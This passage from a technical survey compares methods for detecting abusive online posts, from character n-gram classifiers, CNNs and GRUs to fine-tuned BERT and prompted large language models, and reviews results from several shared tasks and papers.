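Later networks learn to represent posts and to classify them at the same time, adjusting both steps to reduce errors on labelled posts. Given the invented comment "You are a hopeless donkey", a network first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. Embeddings are often 300 numbers long, in which case the comment becomes a table with five rows and 300 columns. They usually come from a program such as word2vec, which learns them from large amounts of ordinary text by predicting words from their neighbours or neighbours from words. "Hopeless" will probably have an embedding close to that of "useless", so what the classifier learns about one word carries over to the other. Embeddings therefore replace hand-made word lists and groups of synonyms.

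A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters over this table. A two-word filter has 600 weights, which the network multiplies by the 600 numbers for each pair of neighbouring words. It then adds up the results for each pair and usually replaces a negative total with zero. One filter might produce 0.1 for "You are", 0 for "are a", 0.3 for "a hopeless" and 2.4 for "hopeless donkey". Max-pooling keeps only the highest value, 2.4, which indicates that the filter's pattern occurred somewhere in the comment.

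Pavlopoulos and colleagues' CNN for Wikipedia has 300 filters for each length from one to four words, so it reduces any comment to 1,200 numbers. Logistic regression turns these into a probability, just as it does with hand-built features. The filters replace word n-grams, with the advantage that they give "useless donkey" and "hopeless donkey" similar values. Filters that slide over letters replace character n-grams in the same way.

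A recurrent network keeps its running summary of the comment in a state, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 128 numbers in its state:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

In these equations x_t is the embedding of word t, h_t is the state after that word, and the W's, U's and b's are learned weights. The function σ maps numbers into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps them into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate r_t controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new state h̃_t. The update gate z_t controls how much of the proposal replaces the old state.

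Suppose one entry of the state is 0.2 after "You are a hopeless". If the proposal for "donkey" is 0.9 and the update gate is 0.75, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.725. For a filler word such as "a", the gate might be close to zero, leaving the state almost unchanged. The state after "donkey" depends on the earlier words "You are", so it would be different in "We fed the donkey". A recurrent state can link words that are far apart without the parser and dependency tuples that researchers had previously needed. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) works similarly but has three gates and a separate memory.

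In the simplest version, logistic regression uses only the state after the last word. If the insult came early in a long comment, little of it may remain by then. An attention layer instead gives each word's state a score e_t and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

The classifier then uses the weighted sum Σ a_t h_t. If the five words of the example score 1, 0, 0, 2 and 3, their weights are about 0.08, 0.03, 0.03, 0.23 and 0.62, so "hopeless" and "donkey" supply 85% of the total weight. These weights replace the ones in a lexicon, and the weight of "donkey" now depends on the words before it.

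### First results on tweets

Gambäck and Sikdar (2017), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks to Classify Hate-Speech*, trained four CNNs with different inputs on 6,655 tweets labelled racist, sexist, both or neither. Random word vectors gave an F1 of 75.6%. Word2vec vectors, which were learned from other text, raised this to 78.3%, mostly by increasing recall. Character n-grams alone gave 77.0%, and adding them to word2vec lowered the word2vec score to 77.4%.

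The researchers also compared their networks with Waseem and Hovy's logistic regression on character n-grams, which had scored 73.9%. According to Mishra and colleagues, that score came from Waseem and Hovy's own 16,907 tweets, a larger collection with a much higher share of abuse, so the lead of 4.4 points means very little. Over the ten test rounds combined, the network found 728 of the 946 sexist tweets but only 30 of the 91 racist ones, labelling the other 61 "neither".

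*One-step and Two-step Classification for Abusive Language Detection on Twitter* (Park and Fung, 2017) made a fairer comparison by running the older methods on the same 18,350 tweets as its neural networks. Its hybrid CNN has filters that span one to three words and others that span three to five characters. The character filters can respond to misspellings and invented hashtags that have no word embedding.

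| System | Weighted F1 | F1, racism | F1, sexism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, character n-grams | 81.4 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| CNN, characters | 81.1 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| CNN, words | 81.6 | 73.1 | 69.4 |
| CNN, words and characters | 82.7 | 73.6 | 70.9 |
| Logistic regression in two steps | 82.4 | 73.1 | 68.3 |

*All figures are percentages.*

The hybrid network beat character n-grams by only 1.3 points overall, but by 4 or 5 points on the two abusive classes. It missed fewer abusive tweets but raised more false alarms. On racism, its recall was 77%, compared with 60% for the n-grams, and its precision was 71%, compared with 81%. Some of this difference may come from how Park and Fung trained the networks rather than from the architecture. They used small batches with equal numbers of each class, which tends to make a classifier flag more posts, and they don't mention doing anything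 similar for logistic regression.

Splitting the older method into two steps also removed most of the overall gap. One logistic regression classifies tweets as abusive or not, and another classifies the abusive ones as racist or sexist. The second step is easy, and both logistic regression and the hybrid network reached an F1 of about 95% on it. On the first step, the hybrid network scored 73.4% and logistic regression 71.1%.

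### Comments that moderators had judged

The best evidence for neural networks from this period comes from Pavlopoulos and two colleagues. They used Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments and 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site whose moderators had accepted or rejected each one. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017), they added Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

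They compared their networks with a word list and with Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier, for which tuning selected logistic regression on character n-grams. The word list was better than most because they built it from the training data. For every reasonably common word, it records what share of the comments containing that word had been rejected by moderators or annotators. A new comment's score is the highest share among its words.

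| Test set | Word list | Character n-grams | CNN | GRU | GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 92.91 | 96.71 | 97.07 | 97.71 | 97.68 |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | 93.95 | 97.13 | 97.86 | 98.42 | 98.38 |
| Greek news comments | 61.59 | 72.06 | 71.34 | 75.10 | 76.15 |

*AUC, in percent. The Greek results are for classifiers trained on 100,000 comments.*

The best network beats the word list by about 5 points on each Wikipedia set and nearly 15 on the Greek comments, but it beats character n-grams by only 1.0, 1.3 and 4.1 points. Moving from a word list to character n-grams achieves 70% to 80% of the total improvement. A site still using a word list could therefore get most of the benefit from a method that was already standard in 2016.

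A point of AUC is arguably worth more near the top of the scale. On 8,000 Wikipedia comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared how well each system and groups of other annotators predicted the combined judgment of ten annotators. The GRU, with an AUC of 98.0%, did as well as a group of seven people, while character n-grams, at 97.0%, did as well as a group of four.

The GRU's larger lead on the Greek comments is harder to interpret. It started from embeddings trained on 5.2 million comments from the same site, while the n-gram classifier had only the 100,000 labelled ones. The CNN, which started from random embeddings, did slightly worse than the n-grams. The extra text may therefore have helped the GRU, although random embeddings had worked better for the CNN during tuning. Training on all 1.45 million labelled comments raised the GRU from 75.1% to 79.4%. The n-gram program couldn't handle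 that many, so it is unclear whether the gap would have grown or shrunk.

The labels also affected measured performance. Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events, so five annotators relabelled 1,500 of the test comments under normal standards. On the same comments, the AUC of the GRU trained on 100,000 comments was 74.4% against the original labels and 80.3% against the new ones.

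Pavlopoulos and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time to find out which ones helped. On the Wikipedia attacks, a plain average of the word embeddings scored 92.8%, no better than the word list. Weighting that average with attention raised the score to 97.1%, and restoring the recurrent state raised it to 97.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which words to emphasise, and word order added little. On the Greek comments, the recurrent state contributed about as much as attention did.

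Attention also gave moderators some insight into the network's decisions. Annotators had highlighted suspicious phrases in the Greek comments, and the attention weights matched their highlights better than the word list did, even though the training data contained no highlights.

The researchers proposed using the network only for the clearer cases and passing the rest to a human moderator. When they set the thresholds so that it handled half of the Greek comments, at least 85% of its acceptances and 85% of its rejections were correct. When it handled every comment, only 59% of its rejections were correct.

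### Tweets without distinctive words

In *Detecting Hate Speech on Twitter Using a Convolution-GRU Based Deep Neural Network*, Zhang, Robinson and Tepper (2018) combined a CNN with a GRU. They hoped the CNN's filters would pick out phrases and the GRU would track their order. They chose a GRU over an LSTM because it has fewer weights to train, which should help with small datasets.

Their network pads or cuts each tweet to 100 words and represents each word as a row of 300 numbers, which gives a 100 × 300 table. "You are a hopeless donkey" would fill the first five rows, with zeros below. One hundred four-word filters turn this into a 100 × 100 table, and pooling over every four positions shrinks it to 25 × 100. The GRU then goes through the 25 positions and produces 100 numbers at each. A final pooling step keeps the highest value that each of the 100 numbers reaches across the positions,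 and the output layer converts these 100 values into a probability for each class.

On seven Twitter datasets, the network beat the better of two support vector machines by 2 to 9 points. Adding a GRU to the CNN improved the score by at most 1 point, which the researchers attributed to tweets being short. The support vector machines used word n-grams, parts of speech and sentiment but no character n-grams, so we can't tell from these results whether the network was better than the strongest hand-built features.

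A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues reported micro F1, which pools the decisions for all classes and is the same as accuracy when every tweet has exactly one label. Their network scored 0.94 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, with the merely offensive ones counted as non-hateful, but a classifier that labelled every tweet non-hateful would have scored the same.

Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, criticised this practice, which one of them had followed in the earlier work, and reported each class separately. The same kind of network had an F1 of only 0.29 for the hateful tweets in that collection. To explain why hateful tweets are so difficult, they measured the share of each tweet's words that occurred in no other class:

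u(t) = number of different words in t that occur only in t's class / number of different words in t

In a collection of 6,579 tweets, about half of the racist and sexist ones had a score of zero. Only 2% of the sexist and 3% of the racist tweets scored 0.4 or more, compared with 17% of the harmless ones. Zhang and Luo concluded that hateful tweets form a "long tail" without distinctive words, and that collecting more of them might not help.

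Class size explains part of this pattern. The collection contained more than forty times as many harmless tweets as racist ones, and a class that large is bound to include more words that occur nowhere else. The measure still shows why a classifier that relies on single words would struggle with these tweets.

Zhang and Luo's solution was a "skipped" CNN, which detects combinations of words with gaps between them. It includes filters that ignore one or two positions in the middle. A filter that covers the first and third of three words can respond in the same way to "hopeless old donkey" and "hopeless little donkey". These filters capture some of the same word relationships as dependency tuples, but only across a fixed distance.

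The skipped CNN improved macro F1 by 1 to 5 points over the best of three earlier systems, which Zhang and Luo rebuilt for the comparison. Its largest gain was for racism in one of the smaller collections, where F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but that class had only about 90 tweets. On the largest collection of racist and sexist tweets, F1 rose by 3 points for racism and 2 for sexism. The comparison again omitted character n-grams.

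The researchers also looked at tweets that the new networks classified correctly and their version of Gambäck and Sikdar's network misclassified. In the two largest racism and sexism collections, often more than half of these tweets had no distinctive words. Zhang and Luo took this as convincing evidence that the new networks worked in the long tail. The evidence is weaker than that, because they didn't subtract the tweets that only the older network got right. Many tweets also had few distinctive words to begin with, so even a random selection of extra successes would have included plenty of them.

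They then read 200 tweets that every method had misclassified. In 46% of them, the hate was implicit, as in stereotypes and metaphors, and another 18% made sense only alongside the rest of the conversation or a linked page. In 24%, words that seemed hateful were equally common in harmless tweets. The researchers disagreed with the labels of the remaining 12%.

### Inside a trained network

The features of a neural network are harder to inspect than a list of n-grams, but Wang (2018) found some ways to do it in *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers*. Wang trained Zhang and colleagues' combined CNN and GRU on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets, then replaced one word at a time with a blank to see how the prediction changed. In many long tweets, particularly those the network wrongly classified as offensive, the prediction depended on only one or two words. In others,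 no single word made much difference.

Wang also collected the tweets that produced the highest value for each of the 100 numbers in the final layer. One number was highest for tweets containing "you" followed by a noun phrase, which is almost exactly the rule that Spertus wrote by hand in 1997. Another was highest for tweets about sports, and a third for tweets in Dutch. Both patterns came from how Davidson and colleagues gathered the data, since some of their search terms had innocent meanings in baseball or in Dutch. Many of the other numbers had no clear interpretation.

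Finally, Wang put every word in the collection into the sentence "they call you ___" and noted which words led the network to classify the sentence as hate speech. After filtering, 101 words remained. Only 26 were in Hatebase, the lexicon that had supplied the search terms. The others included some real insults, but also "waffle", "lactose" and "boutta", a dialect spelling of "about to". Wang concluded that the network was biased against some dialects, because it had learned to associate ordinary dialect words with the hateful tweets in which those words happened to occur.

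## The case for pretrained language models

Wang found that a network trained to detect abuse from 25,000 tweets may treat "waffle" as an insult. Supporters of pretrained language models say that no labelled collection is large enough to teach a classifier both English and what counts as abuse. They propose that the classifier first learn English from unlabelled text, then train on the labelled posts as the last step. They also expect this to save work, because one pretrained network can be used for tweets, news comments and forum posts without new features or a new architecture for each.

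### What pretraining changes

BERT, which Google released in October 2018, made this approach standard. It first splits a post into words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. For each word, it takes the longest piece that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches the beginning of the remainder, and so on. A common word such as "donkey" may stay whole, while "stup1dity" might become "stup", "1", "di" and "ty". A network with one embedding per word would have no embedding for this spelling, but BERT has one for every piece.

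Subword splitting handles disguised spellings less well than character n-grams do. If "stupidity" is a single piece, it shares no piece with the disguised spelling, and the classifier has to infer the insult from the fragments and the surrounding words. Splitting can also go wrong for a whole language. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) note in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* that multilingual BERT does not segment Arabic words and mishandles the Danish letter å.

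The next change concerns context. Word2vec gives "donkey" the same numbers in every sentence. BERT recalculates the numbers for each piece in twelve successive layers. In each layer, piece i receives a weighted sum over all the pieces in the post:

new hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The layer computes the lists q, k and v for each piece by multiplying its current numbers by learned weights, and d is the length of q and k. This resembles the attention that Pavlopoulos and colleagues used, except that every piece has its own set of weights over the others. In "You are a hopeless donkey", the piece "donkey" can draw heavily on "you" and "hopeless". In "We fed the donkey" it can draw on "fed", so the same word ends up with different numbers. (A real layer runs twelve such calculations side by side and passes the result through a further small network.)

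A GRU's state also depends on the surrounding words, but a GRU trained on labelled posts has to learn those dependencies from the labelled posts. BERT learns them from general text. During pretraining, the program hides about 15% of the pieces and adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log P(hidden piece | the rest of the text)

If the network gives the right word a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss; at 0.8 it adds only 0.22. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right words. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, where "waffles" presumably means food. A few hateful tweets are therefore less likely to determine how the model interprets the word, though they still could.

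### Fine-tuning BERT

To turn BERT into an abuse classifier, a developer adds an output layer and continues training on labelled posts. Take the earlier example, "You absolute idi0t, log off". The software splits it into pieces, puts a special marker in front, and pads or cuts the result to a fixed length, often 64 pieces for tweets. The twelve layers then produce 768 numbers for every piece, including the marker. Since the marker has no meaning of its own, its 768 numbers can serve as a summary of the post. The output layer converts this summary h into probabilities:

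p = softmax(Wh + b)

With two classes, W and b contain 1,538 numbers, the only weights that aren't pretrained. Training reduces the same cross-entropy as in logistic regression, but it adjusts BERT's roughly 110 million existing weights as well as the new ones. The steps are very small, so that training on a few thousand posts doesn't erase what the network learned from Wikipedia. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (Malik, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a step size of 0.00002.

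A variant that takes less computation leaves the pretrained network unchanged and uses it for a kind of feature engineering. The developer runs each post through the network once, stores the resulting numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier on them as features.

### The record of the competitions

In a shared task, organisers publish labelled posts, hold back the labels of a test set, and rank the predictions teams submit. Because all teams work on the same posts, their results are easier to compare than those of separate papers, although teams differ in skill and effort as well as method. Six such competitions cover the years in which pretrained models arrived.

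| Competition | Winner | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2018, German tweets | Ensemble of traditional classifiers | 76.8 | Best deep-learning entry, 75.5 |
| TRAC 2018, English Facebook comments | LSTM | 64 (weighted) | – |
| HatEval 2019, English tweets | Support vector machine on pretrained sentence embeddings | 65.1 | Support vector machine on TF-IDF, 45.1 |
| HatEval 2019, Spanish tweets | Two support vector machines using n-grams | 73.0 | Adapted BERT, 72.9 |
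| OffensEval 2019, English tweets | Fine-tuned BERT | 82.9 | CNN, 80.0; support vector machine, 69.0 |
| GermEval 2019, German tweets | BERT with extra pretraining on tweets | 77.0 | Traditional ensemble, 76.8 |
| OffensEval 2020, English tweets | Ensemble of pretrained models | 92.0 | Labelling every tweet inoffensive, 41.9 |

*All scores are macro F1 in percent except for TRAC.*

Both 2018 competitions took place before BERT's release. Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer report in *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task* that the winning team tried deep learning but found it didn't improve their results. The organisers wondered whether neural networks were common among the top entries simply because they were fashionable.

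The TRAC task was to classify comments as openly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive. Kumar, Ojha and colleagues (2018) supplied 12,000 English comments for training in *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media*. Aroyehun and Gelbukh (2018) won with an LSTM, described in *Aggression Detection in Social Media Using Deep Neural Networks*, but they found that their networks needed more data to beat a linear classifier on character n-grams. They got it by translating comments and using a model to label more posts. Pretraining is meant to address this shortage of labelled data, so the LSTM's win at TRAC supports the case for pretraining.

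HatEval produced the strangest results. *FERMI at SemEval-2019 Task 5* describes the winning English entry, which used the variant that needs less computation, keeping the pretrained network fixed. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder turned each tweet into an embedding, which a support vector machine then classified. This entry led the second-placed team by 8 points. A CNN using BERT-like embeddings that its team had trained on 50 million tweets scored only 53.5. According to Basile and colleagues, just 49% of the English submissions beat the organisers' plain TF-IDF baseline.

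Teams could hardly have predicted the test results from their development scores. Baruah, Barbhuiya and Dey (2019), in *ABARUAH at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, compared a bidirectional LSTM with logistic regression on character n-grams. On the development tweets, the best versions scored 74.8 and 74.4 respectively. They submitted the LSTM, which fell to 51 on the test tweets but still came eighth. The test set differed from the training set in some way, and a half-point lead on the development data didn't show which method would do better on the test tweets. On the Spanish tweets, the methods were nearly level, and the TF-IDF baseline, at 70.1, was within 3 points of the winners.

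OffensEval 2019 gave supporters of BERT their best evidence. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that 104 teams tried to separate offensive from inoffensive tweets, and seven of the top ten used BERT. The winners used the standard model with its default settings and trained it for only two passes over the 13,240 training tweets. The best entry without BERT, an ensemble of CNNs and recurrent networks, scored about 81, 2 points behind the winners. With only 860 test tweets, that gap could be luck, but BERT's 14-point lead over the organisers' support vector machine is too large to be explained by chance.

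A team using simple keyword rules still won one part of the same competition, which was to decide whether an offensive tweet was aimed at anyone or was just swearing. The team scored 75.5, ahead of 71.6 for the BERT team that won another part. Only 27 of the 240 test tweets were untargeted, so classifying a few tweets differently could have changed the order.

GermEval 2019 is the hardest result for supporters of BERT to explain. The winners had pretrained BERT further on 6 million German tweets, but they beat the previous year's champions, who entered again without BERT, by only 0.15 points. The older approach had higher accuracy, at 80.0% to 79.4%. Another team fine-tuned an existing German BERT without the extra tweets and scored 76.4. Struß, Siegel and colleagues, in *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task*, were surprised to find no CNN or LSTM among the top three teams. In German,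 at least, BERT had replaced the earlier neural networks but not n-grams. BERT's clearest lead, of more than 3.5 points, was in telling implicit from explicit abuse. The organisers also argued for BERT on the grounds that it matched the traditional systems with less task-specific design work.

The ten leading English entries in OffensEval 2020 all used BERT or closely related pretrained models, and 59 teams finished within 2 points of one another. The top score rose from 82.9 in 2019 to 92.0 in 2020, but most of that increase probably came from an easier test. Zampieri and colleagues used four models, one of them BERT, to label more than 9 million tweets for training, and they selected the test tweets by the same process. People checked the test tweets that the models marked as offensive, but 2,500 of the 3,897 test tweets kept a machine-made "inoffensive" label that nobody checked. Another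 model of the same kind is likely to give those tweets the same label.

### Fourteen detectors on three datasets

Competitions show what the best teams can do with a method, but a comparison of several methods under the same conditions may be more useful to someone choosing one. Malik and colleagues trained 14 detectors on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, on a version of Founta and colleagues' collection with about 100,000 tweets, and on 32,000 tweets from a contest called Twitter Sentiment Analysis, 7% of which were racist or sexist. Three detectors used TF-IDF, three used GloVe (fixed word embeddings similar to word2vec) and eight used BERT or a related model.

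| Dataset | Macro F1, best TF-IDF | Macro F1, best BERT-type | Weighted F1, best TF-IDF | Weighted F1, best BERT-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Founta and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Twitter Sentiment Analysis | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The pretrained models score higher in every comparison, by 4 to 9 points of macro F1 but only 1 or 2 points of weighted F1. Most of the gain is therefore in the small classes, which include the hateful tweets that are most important for a site to find.

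GloVe did no better than TF-IDF overall and did worse on Founta and colleagues' tweets, even though its embeddings came from 2 billion tweets, which are much closer to the test data than Wikipedia and books are. Outside text was therefore not enough by itself to beat TF-IDF. The BERT-type models also had representations that change with context and many more layers of pretrained weights, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

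The comparison also omits the strongest alternative to pretrained models. The TF-IDF detectors used a vocabulary of at most 10,000 words and no character n-grams, although these had raised the F1 of Mehdad and Tetreault's support vector machine by 7 points. That gain was measured on different data, but it is as large as most of the gaps in the table.

### Prompting with a written policy

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labelled posts, and some of the labels become wrong when a site changes its rules. Large language models offer a way around this. Companies train them to predict the next word in a vast amount of text and then to follow instructions, so a site can give a model its policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy.

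Suppose that the policy forbids insulting other users but allows people to quote an insult when they complain about it. The post is "He called me a clown and the moderators did nothing." A fine-tuned classifier would need labelled examples of quoted insults to get this right. The prompt needs one more sentence. It contains the policy, then the post, then a question such as "Does this post break the policy? Answer yes or no." The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software can turn two of these into a score:

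p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" has 0.78, the score is about 0.13, and the site can apply a threshold as it would with any other classifier. The remaining 0.10 is spread across other words, some of which would begin an explanation or a refusal. If a company's service returns only the text of the answer, the site has no score to apply a threshold to.

For supporters, the main advantage of a prompted model is that a site can change its policy quickly. A site such as Gazzetta, which was stricter during violent events, could give the model stricter wording the same afternoon and restore the usual wording a week later. Moderators can also read the policy, unlike the 110 million weights of a trained classifier, but reading it doesn't tell them how the model will apply it.

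### Prompted and fine-tuned models in 2026

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on 17 English tasks, 15 of which are classification. They prompted GPT5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on each task separately. They also collected the best published result for each task. Thirteen of these came from BERT or similar models, many of them ensembles.

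| Task | GPT5-mini, prompted | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not (OffensEval 2020) | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Hateful or offensive, or neither (HASOC 2019) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Misogynistic or not (AMI 2018) | 70.9 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Sexist or not (EDOS) | 73.0 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| Hateful or not (HatEval 2019) | 66.8 | 55.7 | 70.8 |
| Category of sexism (EDOS) | 41.9 | 65.5 | 73.3 |
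| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 40.8 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 55.3 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

*Macro F1 in percent; the average includes a few tasks with other measures.*

Prompting trails fine-tuning by nearly 13 points on average, but by only about 2 points (74.6 to 77.0) on the five tasks that only require deciding whether a post is abusive. The gap is much larger on finer distinctions, such as between hateful and merely offensive posts, where research teams have drawn the line in different places. A model that has not been given a team's labels may draw the line somewhere other than where that team did.

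A full written policy might close some of this gap. Edman and colleagues' template for yes/no tasks names a category, such as "hateful", but doesn't define it. If GPT5-mini received the same wording, the experiment tested its ordinary understanding of the word rather than its ability to apply a policy. Edman and colleagues mention earlier work that got promising results by adding definitions or asking the model to reason in steps.

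The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B has about 36 times as many weights as BERT, yet on average it scores half a point below the best published systems. The comparison slightly favors those systems, because they are the best of many attempts and often combine several models for a single task, while Qwen3-4B had no such tailoring. Training one copy on 36 datasets together raised the average to 70.3. Even so, years of growth in language models have not put them far ahead of BERT on these datasets.

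HatEval is the exception, and seven years of methods can be compared on the same English test tweets. The organisers' TF-IDF baseline scored 45.1, Baruah and colleagues' LSTM 51, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 55.7, the 2019 winner 65.1 and the prompted GPT5-mini 66.8. GPT5-mini, the only one of these systems not trained on HatEval's labelled tweets, did best, probably because training on those tweets teaches a model to flag certain words regardless of context. Baruah and colleagues found that their network flagged tweets because they contained a gendered insult or a hashtag about a border wall, even when the writer was using the insult about themselves. Fine-tuning can cause the same error in a much larger model.

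### Contamination and unstable answers

Critics suspect that large language models were trained on the test posts. HatEval's tweets and labels have been public for years, and outsiders can't check whether a commercial model was trained on them. If the training data included the labels, a high score could reflect memorization. This worry applies less to BERT, whose pretraining text was older than most of these datasets and didn't come from Twitter.

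GPT5-mini's scores suggest that it had not memorised HatEval's labels. The published files put all of a tweet's labels on one line, covering whether it is hateful, whether it targets an individual and whether it is aggressive. A model that had memorised those lines should do well on every question, but GPT5-mini scored only 35.0 on the task about targets and aggression, against 77.8 for the fine-tuned model. Memory of the tweets without their labels could still have helped a little. Any contamination would inflate prompting's scores, so it can't explain why prompting did worse on most tasks.

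The objection about stability is more serious for a site that has to treat its users alike. Edman and colleagues cite work in which prompted models invented content or refused to process a post. Refusals are most likely on the posts that matter most, and the site needs a rule for handling them. While fine-tuning their own models, Edman and colleagues also found that asking for a letter, such as A or B, worked substantially better than asking for the name of the class. Two phrasings that mean the same thing to a moderator can therefore give different results. A site can settle on one wording and test it on labelled posts, but it will have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

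### Labels, computing and delay

N-gram classifiers and fine-tuned models usually need thousands of labelled posts for training, while a prompted model needs none. A site still needs some labelled posts to measure the prompted model's error rate.

Prompting takes the most computation of the three methods. A post of 140 characters contains 411 runs of three to five characters, so an n-gram classifier has to look up and add at most 411 weights. BERT has twelve layers of about 7 million weights each and uses all of them for every piece. A 64-piece post therefore takes about 5 billion multiplications, more than 10 million times as many operations as the n-gram classifier needs. A prompted model with 4 billion weights that processes a 500-piece policy and a 64-piece post needs about 400 times as many multiplications as BERT, or about 50 times as many if the software stores its calculations for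 the policy and reuses them.

These ratios overstate the difference in delay, because a graphics processor does thousands of multiplications at once. But they help explain why a site with millions of comments a day might hesitate to use the larger models. An n-gram classifier can run on an ordinary computer, while the larger models require specialised hardware or paying someone who has it. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers needs still more computation, since it has to run once for each word or part of a word it writes.

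Some smaller pretrained models take less time to train. Malik and colleagues timed each training pass and found that Small BERT, a two-layer version, was the quickest of the BERT family. Its best macro F1 was 0.75 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and 0.66 on Founta and colleagues', 1 or 2 points below full BERT. ALBERT ("A Lite BERT") was the slowest. Its layers share one set of weights, which saves memory but doesn't reduce computation. Malik and colleagues recommended a small version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, as the best compromise between accuracy and speed.

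Fine-tuning a large model has become cheaper too. For their 4-billion-weight models, Edman and colleagues used QLoRA, a method that compresses the original weights, leaves them unchanged, and learns a small correction to each table of weights W:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Training this way on about 650,000 examples took roughly a day on a single high-end processor, compared with 10 hours for a model with 0.6 billion weights and four days for one with 32 billion.

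A site could also combine the methods, using an n-gram classifier for the clear cases and a larger model for the doubtful ones. If one post in ten is doubtful, the bill for the larger model falls by 90%. But the n-gram classifier can, with high confidence, misclassify an insult made of polite words, and that post would never be sent to the larger model, which might have caught it.

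## The case that data matter more than the model

In the comparisons so far, replacing an older model with a newer one usually gained a few points of F1. Some researchers think the training posts and the rules for labelling them make a much larger difference. If they are right, a site with a limited budget should spend it on labelling its own comments well, and an ordinary classifier will be good enough. Testing this requires changing the model while keeping the data fixed, and then the reverse.

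### Four models trained on four datasets

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment of this kind in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt several published detectors, four of which sort posts into two classes. A logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) use character n-grams, while an LSTM and Zhang and colleagues' combination of a CNN and a GRU process words in order. The LSTM's designers had reported a major improvement from adding decision trees, but Gröndahl and colleagues found that the released code worked better without the trees.

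The researchers then trained each design on four datasets:

- Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments;
- Davidson and colleagues' tweets, with the merely offensive ones counted as ordinary;
- Waseem and Hovy's tweets, with racism and sexism merged;
- 2,435 tweets from Zhang and colleagues, 414 of them hateful, mostly towards refugees and Muslims.

| Model | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Refugees and Muslims |
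|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Multilayer perceptron, characters | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CNN and GRU, words | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, words | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

*Macro F1, with training and test posts from the same dataset.*

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the models are about equally good. This is true on Wikipedia, where the best and worst models are only 2 points apart. On the other three datasets the gap is 5 to 7 points, as large as many of the improvements reported in other papers. The combined network leads on three datasets, but the two character models lead on the fourth, which is so small that the order could be due to chance. Averaged over all four datasets, the models range only from about 0.77 to 0.80.

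### The same models on other people's data

Next, the researchers trained each model on the data from its original paper and tested it on all four test sets.

| Model and training data | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | (0.86) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | (0.86) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
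| CNN and GRU, Davidson | 0.11 | (0.70) | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| CNN and GRU, Waseem and Hovy | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.83) | 0.44 |
| CNN and GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | (0.81) |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy | 0.23 | 0.33 | (0.78) | 0.47 |
| *Flag every post* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| *Flag no posts* | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

*Macro F1. Parentheses mark tests on the dataset that supplied the training posts. The last two rows follow from the size of each class.*

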